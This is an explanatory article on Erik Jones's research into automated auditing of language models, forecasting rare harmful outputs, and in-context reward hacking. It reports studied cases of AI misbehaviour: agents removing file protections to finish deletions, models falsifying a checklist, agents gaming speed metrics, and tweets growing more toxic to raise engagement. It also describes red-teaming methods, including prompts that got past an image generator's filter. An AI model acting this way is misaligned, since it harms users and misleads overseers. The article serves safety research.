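# Erik Jones on automated auditing of language models and in-context reward hacking

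## Who is Erik Jones, and what does his research ask?

Erik Jones is a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He studies the failures of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and in particular how developers can discover those failures before millions of users encounter them. Most of his papers on the subject either build a method for finding failures or show that an accepted way of testing misses them.

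Jones earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science at Stanford, then went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a PhD with Jacob Steinhardt, according to his fellowship profile, the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones*. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, chose him for the 2022 class of its Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which supports doctoral students in AI safety. Steinhardt, who co-wrote much of the work discussed below, is an assistant professor of statistics and computer science. He is also the founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*.

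In February 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team on its *Alignment Science Blog* and named Jones as a member. The team's topics were automated red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave), monitoring models in use, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists him as still at Anthropic in March 2026.

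Erik Jones's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography (*Erik Jones*), lists no dissertation, but it shows that his early papers, from 2020 and 2021, were about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. One is about defending classifiers against deliberate typos, and another is about how letting them decline to answer can widen the gaps between groups of people. A classifier's mistakes fit in a small table, but a language model's don't, because it can write anything.

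### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a user's prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. For example, if the prompt is the opening of a Python function with a comment asking for the largest number that divides n evenly, the model may give a high probability to "for", since a loop is a natural way to begin, and tiny probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

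How the software picks each token affects testing. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt may produce a good answer ninety-nine times and a bad one on the hundredth. A tester who tries each prompt once will usually miss the bad answer.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights and on the text in its context window. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same afterwards unless somebody trains the model further. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can run the model and inspect its probabilities; others let outsiders send prompts and read the replies. The context window is the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. It holds the prompt, the conversation so far, and any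 documents or search results that the software has added. New text there can change the model's behaviour a good deal without changing the weights.

Developers also train most public models to refuse harmful requests, which makes harmful answers less likely but seldom impossible. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that a model that refuses a query on most tries can still give useful instructions if someone repeats the query enough times.

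### Why a clean test is weak evidence

Before release, developers run models on fixed sets of test questions and bring in red-teamers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual red-teamers as subject-matter experts, crowdworkers and automated methods, including language models. All of this testing is small in scale compared with use after release. Jones and colleagues say that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

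If a fraction *p* of queries leads to a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a day with a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures. Even if the test finds no failures, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion queries.

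This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that test queries resemble real ones. Results can be worse when users ask things that the test set leaves out. A thousand clumsy summaries a day may be tolerable, since each does little harm, but even one response that explains how to make a toxic gas may be too many.

A bigger test set is of limited help because someone still has to choose what to put in it and what to count as a failure. Two of Jones's early papers with Steinhardt, from 2022 and 2023, are about those choices.

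### Hypotheses from psychology

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, worked mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model that completed computer programs. Researchers can run code to see whether it works, but the number of possible programs is endless, and the same mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, can be written in many different ways. Counting wrong answers therefore shows little about which kinds of mistake a model tends to make, and some kinds do far more harm than others.

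The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had faced a similar problem. They could not look inside their subjects' minds, so they wrote questions that would expose a particular irrationality if it was there. One famous question showed the framing effect, in which wording that should be irrelevant changes people's decisions. People preferred saving 200 lives for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving 600, but the preference reversed when the same choice was described in terms of deaths.

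Jones and Steinhardt used each such bias to form a hypothesis about code models, then tested it in an experiment with two measurements. For framing, they hypothesized that Codex would rely on irrelevant material in its prompt. They put an unrelated function in front of each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. The function's body was one useless line, such as `pass` (do nothing) or `return False`. Codex wrote working programs 32.9% of the time on the original problems, but only 2.4% to 10.6% of the time with the extra function in front, depending on the line.

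Any sort of confusion could lower accuracy, so the other measurement is stronger evidence. Averaged over the five lines tested, 81% of Codex's answers included the useless line word for word, compared with 4.5% without the added function. CodeGen, a code model from Salesforce with public weights, behaved similarly.

The researchers also drew predictions from three other biases. One was anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they see. To test for a similar effect, the researchers put a similar but faulty solution in the prompt, and pieces of it reappeared in Codex's answers. Another was the availability heuristic, people's tendency to assume that what comes easily to mind is common. For this test, they asked for operations in an unusual order, such as adding numbers before squaring. Accuracy dropped from 50% to 17%, though on only twelve combinations of operations,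 and Codex often wrote the more familiar order instead.

The most worrying result came from a test for attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easier question than the one asked. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for code to delete all files that import *every* package on a list. With at most two packages, the code was right for 90% of prompts. With three or more, Codex wrote code that deleted files it should have kept for at least 80% of prompts. In one example with four packages, the program deleted any file that imported the first. A user may not be able to undo this error, and the researchers had predicted its form before they tested for it.

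The experiments do not depend on Codex thinking like a person, and some of the results have a simpler possible explanation. Jones and Steinhardt themselves raised the possibility that programmers on GitHub, the site that supplied Codex's training data, often leave the next function empty when the last one is empty. Copying `pass` could then be a good prediction of the next code even though it doesn't do what the user asked. The two researchers also repeated two of the human experiments on GPT-3, an OpenAI text model. Its estimates of quantities like the length of the Mississippi moved towards a suggested number more often than away from it, but there were only 14 questions and about 41% of the replies were gibberish.

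The percentages describe the models of 2022. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites work in which GPT-4 largely overcame the intuitive errors that GPT-3 had made on psychologists' tests. The general approach has dated less than the percentages. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of the models.

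The weakness of this method is that its hypotheses come from a list of human biases, which leads a tester to failures that resemble human ones. Jones and Steinhardt expected that machine learning systems might also err in ways no familiar system does, and they wrote that researchers would need methods that start from the model itself to find those errors.

### Letting a program name the failures

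In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) built MultiMon, a program that looks for faults in systems that turn text into images, video or 3D scenes. Many of these systems first pass the text through CLIP, a model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences that mean different things should get different embeddings. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" get nearly identical embeddings, the image generator has almost nothing to distinguish them by, and at least one of the two pictures will probably be wrong.

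MultiMon used this in three steps:

1. It compared every pair of sentences in a large collection and kept the 150 pairs that CLIP embedded most alike, provided that a separate text model judged their meanings to be different.
2. It gave those pairs to a language model such as GPT-4 in a single prompt and asked what general kinds of failure they had in common.
3. It had the language model write new pairs to fit each description.

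The first step needs no pictures, which saves time because generating a single output took over a minute on some of the systems they studied.

With GPT-4, MultiMon found 14 kinds of failure, including ignoring negation, confusing "few" with "many", and mixing up the relative positions of objects. To check whether these failures appeared in the generated images, two of the researchers labelled images for 100 of MultiMon's new pairs and 100 pairs from a comparison program that started from random sentences, without knowing which program each pair came from. At least one image was wrong in 80% of MultiMon's pairs and about 20% of the comparison program's.

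Tong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was simply reciting defects of CLIP that it had read about during training. They asked language models to list CLIP's failures without showing them the 150 pairs. The models came up with only 2 of the 14, and their descriptions were poor guides to new examples, so most of the discovery came from the search through the sentences. Some of the faults, such as negation, were already known from earlier benchmarks, but nobody had told the program to look for them.

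Attackers can use a tool like this too. In less than ten minutes, the researchers used two of the failure types to write harmless-looking prompts that passed the safety filter of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and produced gory pictures. They sent the company their results before publishing. They argued that releasing the method would help developers more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one failure and gains little from finding more, while a developer has to find them all and can also search real users' queries. That argument is persuasive as long as the developer can fix the failures it finds. By the researchers' own account, this was doubtful for CLIP, because correcting it would have meant retraining most of the systems built on it.

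The image generators in the study are now several generations old, but Jones's later work took up the paper's closing demand for evaluation that improves as models do and is not "bottlenecked by human ingenuity". MultiMon met that demand only in part, because it caught failures in which two different sentences are treated as the same, and it relied on an embedding that took little compute to compare. Tong and colleagues thought the idea could extend to language models, but left it to others to find a comparison that would take equally little compute there.

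### Three assumptions

Ordinary testing depends on people thinking of the failures to look for. Jones's 2023 work on language models instead uses a search algorithm, ARCA, to look for them, and his 2025 work forecasts failures too rare to have shown up in any test.

Testers also assume that a model behaves in use as it does in a fixed test. The Codex experiments shared this assumption, since they used one prompt and one answer for each problem. In use, a model often receives information about the effects of its last answer. In a 2024 paper with Alexander Pan as first author, Jones and his co-authors studied how a model in this situation can come to pursue a measurable goal at the expense of its real purpose, with no change to its weights.

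Developers also judge each model by what it will do alone, but a person with a harmful task can use several. In another 2024 paper, Jones, Anca Dragan and Steinhardt asked what such a person could do by giving different parts of the task to different models, each of them safe when tested separately.

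## Can a program find a model's failures before release?

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a person writes a function that scores text for a worrying behaviour, and a search algorithm called ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) looks for text that scores highly. Unlike the Codex experiments, the method doesn't start from a list of human biases, and unlike MultiMon, it doesn't rely on an embedding that takes little compute to compare.

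The score, which they call an auditing objective, rates a prompt and an output together. To look for unprovoked toxic text, they use the sum of how inoffensive the prompt is and how toxic the output is. To look for abrupt changes of language, they use the sum of how French the prompt is and how English the output is. The person writing the score doesn't need to know which words will cause the failure.

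The search is hard because the output has to be what the model writes after that prompt under greedy decoding. GPT-2, one of the models in the study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts, and very few of them lead to any given failure. Text also can't change by small amounts, since there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the usual method of nudging numbers towards a better value doesn't work directly.

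### How ARCA searches

ARCA replaces the strict requirement, that the output be the model's greedy answer, with a softer one. It looks for the prompt *x* and output *o* that maximize

φ(*x*, *o*) + λ log *p*(*o* | *x*)

Here φ is the auditing objective, *p*(*o* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to the whole output given the prompt, and λ is a weight the auditor chooses. The first term favours pairs that show the behaviour, and the second favours outputs the model is likely to write.

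If the second term gets high enough, it guarantees a real failure. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. None of these factors is larger than 1, so the product can't be larger than the smallest one. If the product is above 0.5, every token has a probability above 0.5 and is more likely than any alternative, so greedy decoding produces exactly this output.

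Greedy decoding can also produce an output whose probability is well below 0.5. Three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each give an output with a probability of 0.064, but greedy decoding still picks all three if no other token reaches 0.4 at any step. Jones and colleagues found that the search often succeeded with outputs whose probability was well below 0.5.

The program starts with random tokens in both the prompt and the output. It changes the token at one position while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next position. It keeps cycling through the positions until the output is the model's greedy answer and the auditing objective is high enough, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

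To be certain of finding the best replacement for a single token, ARCA would have to run the model once for each of the 50,000 candidates. Instead, it makes a shortlist using a quick estimate with two parts. For a token in the middle of the output, the first part is the candidate's probability given the text before it. ARCA computes this part exactly, because one run of the model gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

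The second part is the candidate's effect on the auditing objective and on the probability of the tokens after it. ARCA estimates this from gradients, which show how the score would change if the numbers representing a token shifted slightly. A gradient is only reliable close to the token where ARCA computes it, and the best replacement may be far from the current token. ARCA therefore averages gradients computed at several randomly chosen tokens. It adds the two parts, ranks all candidates, calculates the true score for the top few and keeps the best. It updates prompt tokens in a similar way.

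Earlier methods estimated everything from a gradient. For the probability term, that gradient shows how a token affects later tokens, but not how likely the token itself is. The last position in the output has no later tokens, so the gradient there is zero and these methods have no guide to which final token the model would write.

### Tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J

The researchers tested ARCA on the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Both models are small by current standards and neither was trained to refuse harmful requests, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt, which ranks candidates by a single gradient at the current token, and GBDA, an attack that adjusts the probabilities of tokens at each position and takes the most likely token at the end.

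In the first test, the output was fixed and the program had to find a prompt that led to it. The targets were short comments from news sites that at least half of the human annotators had rated toxic, including 592 comments of three tokens. Prompts could not share tokens with the output, which ruled out copying. On three-token targets, ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA all failed more often than they succeeded, though some targets may have had no prompt that could produce them. Among targets that at least one method reached in at least one run, ARCA succeeded on GPT-2 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. ARCA did better than AutoPrompt in this test because it averages gradients.

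A gentler version of the test used the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. ARCA found prompts that made GPT-2 produce 72% of the names, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. Some of the prompts exposed plain errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

ARCA and AutoPrompt differed more when they had to find the prompt and the output together. The task was to find a prompt with no toxic words that led to an output with at least one. ARCA reliably found examples on both models, and AutoPrompt found none. ARCA succeeded because it computes part of its estimate exactly, which lets it choose output tokens that fit the text before them. Searches for French or German prompts with English continuations had similar results.

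ARCA cannot run on GPT-3 because OpenAI has not published its weights. The researchers instead took 100 three-token prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic comments and sent them to GPT-3. About half produced the same first token as on GPT-2, but only a fifth produced toxic text. An auditor can therefore search a small open model for prompts to try on a closed one.

### Limits of search

ARCA needs access to a model's weights, which seriously restricts outside auditors. Jones and colleagues left auditing through an ordinary query interface to future work. Developers have the weights of their own models, but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a model has none. In the first GPT-2 test, ARCA missed 42% of the three-token targets that some run had shown to be reachable.

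Many of the prompts were also gibberish. Adding a bonus for prompts to which the model assigned high probability, and setting the opening words in advance, made them more readable, but many were still odd. A 2022 method by Ethan Perez and others used a language model to write the prompts, which produced more natural text but required much more computation.

The auditing objective can fail too. When the researchers scored toxicity with a neural classifier, the search returned nontoxic text that the classifier rated as toxic, a small case of reward hacking. They switched to a cruder score that rated each token separately and summed the ratings. The new score was harder to exploit, but it misses insults made entirely of harmless words.

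A developer could use the same score to filter answers while the model is in use. Jones and colleagues argued that filters also block harmless text that happens to score highly, which can affect some groups of people more than others. Filtering also takes time, so it may be too slow for a model that gives instructions to a car. Auditing doesn't slow the model down, but it only helps if somebody fixes the failures it finds.

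Since 2025, AI agents, which can audit a model through conversation, have taken over much of this work. With Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool, a researcher describes a suspected problem, and an auditor model invents a scenario, simulates the results of any tools and holds a long conversation with the model under test, according to *ANCHOR* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. To measure how well such agents do, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to admit to those behaviours. Their agent talked with each model, logged its findings and made up to ten guesses, which included the correct behaviour about 37% of the time. The rate rose above 50% when another model generated varied prompts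 for the agent, which helped more than tools for looking inside the model being tested. Open misbehaviour is easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found that a person working with an agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, so in May 2026 Anthropic added an option to run Petri with the instructions and software that a model has in real use.

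### Forecasting failures from near misses

Optimization can also find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, as Jones and colleagues pointed out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A four-token string of gibberish may reliably make a model fail, but if nobody will ever type it, that failure says little about whether the model is safe to release. Their method instead uses a sample of the queries people might send to estimate how bad the worst one will be in a much larger sample.

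The method relies on elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether an answer was bad, so it treats two queries that both got a refusal as the same, even if one would get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Elicitation probability captures this difference, which gives information about failures that haven't happened yet.

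To use it, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), with natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*, which lies between 0 and 1, but has no upper or lower limit. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Then they fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

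Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has one of 0.01. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the line goes through just these two points:

| Rank of query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 (forecast) |
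| 1 in 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score. This is equivalent to shrinking the exponent of the probability by a third, as happened between the measured values of 10⁻³ and 10⁻². Shrinking it by a third again gives 10⁻¹·³³, or 0.046, for 10,000 queries, and once more gives 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹, or 0.13, for 100,000. The developer should therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one that produces a bad answer about one time in eight, even though no query in the test did so more than 1% of the time.

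Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction of draws above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues had only an informal argument that elicitation scores should belong to this type, so the main evidence for the method is how accurate its forecasts were.

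### How good the forecasts were

For the main test, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 queries about each. They measured elicitation probabilities on two Claude models and their base models. They then made forecasts from small samples and checked those forecasts against much larger samples.

When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% did, but the average error was about a factor of fifty, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. A forecast from a single small test is therefore a rough warning.

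The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so these forecasts overestimate the risk more often than they underestimate it. A simpler method, the log-normal fit, was too low 72% of the time. It fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary queries influence its shape far more than the few dangerous ones.

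Most of these results are based on the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because the model can compute that in a single run, so the same information in different words didn't count. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

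Besides the danger from the worst query, small chances of a harmful answer add up over many queries, even if no single query looks alarming. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, again with smaller errors than the log-normal fit.

They also applied the method to cases without a hostile user. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions developers use to set up a model as, for example, a sales or health assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's estimates of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. But a model's choice between two written options may not predict well what it does when it can act freely.

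All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A developer can approximate this by sampling past traffic or running a small beta test. The assumption is wrong when attackers change their approach after seeing what fails, or when users find new uses for a more capable model. Real deployments are also well beyond the range in which anyone has checked these forecasts. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, since checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean running billions of queries.

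### Measuring the tail with fewer samples

The method needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a small one by brute force takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events.

They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample from the copy, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The estimate for the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, the technique matched brute-force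 estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their brute-force results also show that trying each query only once can miss many failures. They sent 313 harmful queries, with no jailbreaks, to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the queries when they took one greedy answer per query, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per query.

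When Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the underlying question, although estimates for many wordings together gave good predictions for queries outside the sample. The technique requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, so that model's mistakes and blind spots affect the estimate.

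### Searching for kinds of query

A forecast can show that a model will fail on some query without showing what ordinary users might be asking when it does. Jones returned to search methods with this problem in mind, as last author of the work on abstractive red-teaming. In that work, Rahn and colleagues searched for categories of query instead of exact prompts. A category is a plain description, such as queries in Chinese that ask about family roles, and it covers many queries that people might type.

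They used 1.4 million queries from public datasets to train one model to propose categories and another to write queries that fit them. For each category, the program sends 16 queries to the model under test, a third model scores how badly each answer breaks a rule, such as one against sexism, and the category's score is the average. One version of the search uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to propose categories with higher scores. The other keeps the five worst exchanges found so far, has a language model describe what the queries have in common, and tries new queries based on all or part of that description.

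With about 100,000 queries, both versions found higher-scoring categories than random sampling in every comparison. A filter removed queries that openly asked for bad behaviour, so the search could focus on unexpected failures. Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology. When asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as if remembering a childhood in China.

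These failures are easier to act on than gibberish, because a developer can write new training examples for the whole category. The numerical comparison is less reliable, because the model that scored the final categories was also the one the search optimized against. The same setup led ARCA to exploit errors in its toxicity classifier. The published examples are readable and plainly break the rules, so the search did find real failures, but the scores don't show how often they happen. To estimate that, a developer would also need to know how much real traffic falls into each category.

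## How can a model come to game its goal while in use?

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Alexander Pan, Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, studies how a model reacts to the results of its own actions, such as an error message from a program it ran or the number of likes on its last post. ARCA, the forecasts and abstractive red-teaming do not test this. The account below of the paper's findings is second-hand, from Gallego's *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) and *LCO* (2026) by Wan, Chen and colleagues.

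### Reward hacking with and without training

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measurable goal while failing the purpose behind it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two functions. The true objective, *r*\*(*x*, *y*), is how good an output *y* is for a prompt *x*, and nobody can measure it directly. The proxy objective, *r̃*(*x*, *y*), is a score that developers can compute. Hacking occurs when optimization favours outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true objective. ARCA produced a small-scale example when it found harmless text that a classifier rated as toxic.

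Most research on reward hacking concerns training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model's weights to raise the reward model's score. If people tended to choose authoritative-sounding answers, the language model can raise its score by sounding authoritative, whether or not it is right. More training may not help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained small open models on grid puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden score for safe behaviour. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

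In-context reward hacking requires no training. The model's weights stay the same, but it adapts to earlier attempts and their results as they accumulate in its context. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of reward hacking that occurs at inference, where the reward may come from a user's stated goal or from the model's surroundings.

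Clearing the context should remove what the model learned from it, but many agents now keep notes from one task to the next. In an experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models kept a memory across a series of text games, and once a model had started to hack, it tended to do so again.

### Around the loop

Suppose a company uses a model to write social media posts and asks it to increase engagement. The model writes a post, and readers like it, share it or ignore it. The company's software adds the post and its engagement figures to the model's context and prompts the model to write a better one. The model compares its earlier attempts, writes a new post, and the cycle repeats.

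An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A post has quality *q* and provocation *c*. Its engagement is *q* + 2*c*, and its true value is *q* − *c*. The agent starts with *q* = 5 and *c* = 0, and in the next round it can add one unit of either.

| Post | Engagement | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 5 |
| One more unit of quality | 6 | 6 |
| One more unit of provocation | 7 | 4 |

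An agent that chooses posts by engagement prefers the provocative one. After four rounds of added provocation, engagement is 13 and the true value is 1. The agent doesn't need to know the formula for either, because it can infer which posts to imitate from a few old ones and their engagement figures.

The result depends on how much provocation raises engagement. If engagement were *q* + ½*c*, the agent would gain more by improving quality, and the same goal would do no harm for a while. But once the agent had written the best post it could, only provocation would raise engagement further, and the agent would use it even to gain half a point.

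Gallego reports that Pan, Jones and their co-authors found two ways this kind of hacking can happen. In one, output refinement, the model keeps rewriting a piece of text, as in the example above. According to Wan and colleagues, GPT-4 ran a Twitter account in the 2024 paper, and its tweets became more toxic as it tried to make them more engaging.

In policy refinement, the model changes its strategy for acting, usually because something went wrong. An agent told to delete a list of items may get an error because one of them is protected. It could skip that item and tell the user, or it could remove the protection and try again. Removing the protection completes more of the task, and an agent that treats the error only as an obstacle may do so. Wan and colleagues say that a GPT-3.5 agent in the 2024 paper tried to delete protected files for this reason.

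Jones and his coauthors define in-context reward hacking as an agent becoming more helpful by the standard of its instructions, but less safe, than it was at the start of the loop. A test of only the agent's first action can't detect this change.

### Running the loops again

Wan and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-405B. For tweets, they counted the runs in which toxicity tended to rise from one version to the next. If toxicity only drifted at random, this would happen in about half the runs. It happened in 85% of runs with Llama, 76% with GPT-4, 69% with Qwen and 55% with GPT-3.5. The result for GPT-3.5 was close to chance, although its average upward trend was statistically significant. GPT-3.5 scored the engagement in place of real readers.

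They also tried a version with several competing agents, all of which saw the most engaging tweet from each round. With GPT-4, toxicity rose in 69% of these runs, so competition did not make the problem worse than with a single agent.

In the policy refinement experiments, the agents used simulated software tools, and GPT-4 judged whether they had done anything unsafe. Without safeguards, they did so in 22% to 33% of tasks. The researchers then varied the number of errors the tools could return. With GPT-3.5, unsafe behaviour rose from 10% of runs with no errors to 32% with up to two, then fell to 8% with up to three, perhaps because the agent gave up. With GPT-4, it fell from 10% with no errors to 4% with up to two, since GPT-4 tended to stop when it couldn't finish the task safely. These results support policy refinement as an explanation for GPT-3.5 only. They also suggest that errors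 don't cause all of the unsafe behaviour, because both models behaved unsafely in 10% of the runs without errors.

### When the judge is also a model

A loop can go wrong even when its score is meant to measure quality itself. Engagement, by contrast, is an obviously poor measure of a post's value. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote the essay. After five rounds with GPT-3.5, the judge's scores had risen well above those of human graders using the same rubric, and the human scores had fallen in the last round.

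A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop rather than from GPT-3.5 being a generous grader. The gap between judge and humans also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. Jane Pan and her colleagues suspect that a model playing both roles makes the same mistakes in each when it reads the same text. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human graders found that its essays were still improving in the later rounds.

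Jane Pan and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from the phenomenon in Alexander Pan's paper. His paper looked for harmful side effects of pursuing a goal, such as toxicity, while they compared a single goal, a good essay, with an imperfect measure of it.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, showed that feedback can lead a model to a hack it would almost never try at first. They asked models to verify that a checklist was complete, but some items assigned to the model were unfinished. The model got a high reward only if it edited the file to show everything as done. After each failure, the researchers showed the model its low reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in about 2% of runs with repeated reflection. For the other models, all from OpenAI, the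 rate rose from almost zero to as much as 97%.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the model could earn the reward only by cheating. The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on single attempts, because 10,000 of them gave no sign of what GPT-4o-mini would do after a few rounds of feedback. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

### Wrong tests and long searches

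Newer models have similar trouble with feedback that is wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took programming problems with example tests and swapped the expected answers of two tests, so that no correct program could pass them. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program, up to eight times. A separate set of correct tests, which the model never saw, measured whether the program worked.

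All six models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended up with fewer correct programs than they wrote on the first attempt. Claude's results got worse with each revision, although they kept improving on the same kind of problem with correct tests. GPT-5 often broke its program to satisfy a wrong test and then repaired it when a correct test appeared.

Most of the models rarely inserted a special case for the wrong test and left the rest of the program alone. More often, they treated their first interpretation of the problem as mistaken and rewrote the program to solve a different one. Chen and colleagues count this as in-context reward hacking because the new program fits the feedback better but solves the user's problem less well. It could also be described as misplaced trust, since a human programmer who trusted the tests might do the same, and the result does not show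 that the models had identified the tests as wrong.

Longer loops give a model more chances to find ways to raise its score without serving the task's purpose. An earlier study, appended to *SpecBench* by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), tested this on 43 Kernel-Bench tasks, which ask for faster versions of the small programs that do a neural network's calculations on graphics chips. The agent saw how fast its program ran in isolation, and the researchers also measured whether the program sped up the training of a whole model. They counted a case as hacking if the isolated speed improved but the training speed did not. The hacking rate rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100.

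The study calls this figure a hacking rate in its abstract and a gap between proxy success and real success in its results. It also gives an overall hacking rate of 73.8% for Kernel-Bench, so the rise over time is more informative than the exact levels. Some of these cases may be genuine improvements that made no difference to a larger program. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents make most of their real gains early and later increasingly find ways to raise only the visible score. The same thing happens in the invented example once quality can't go any higher.

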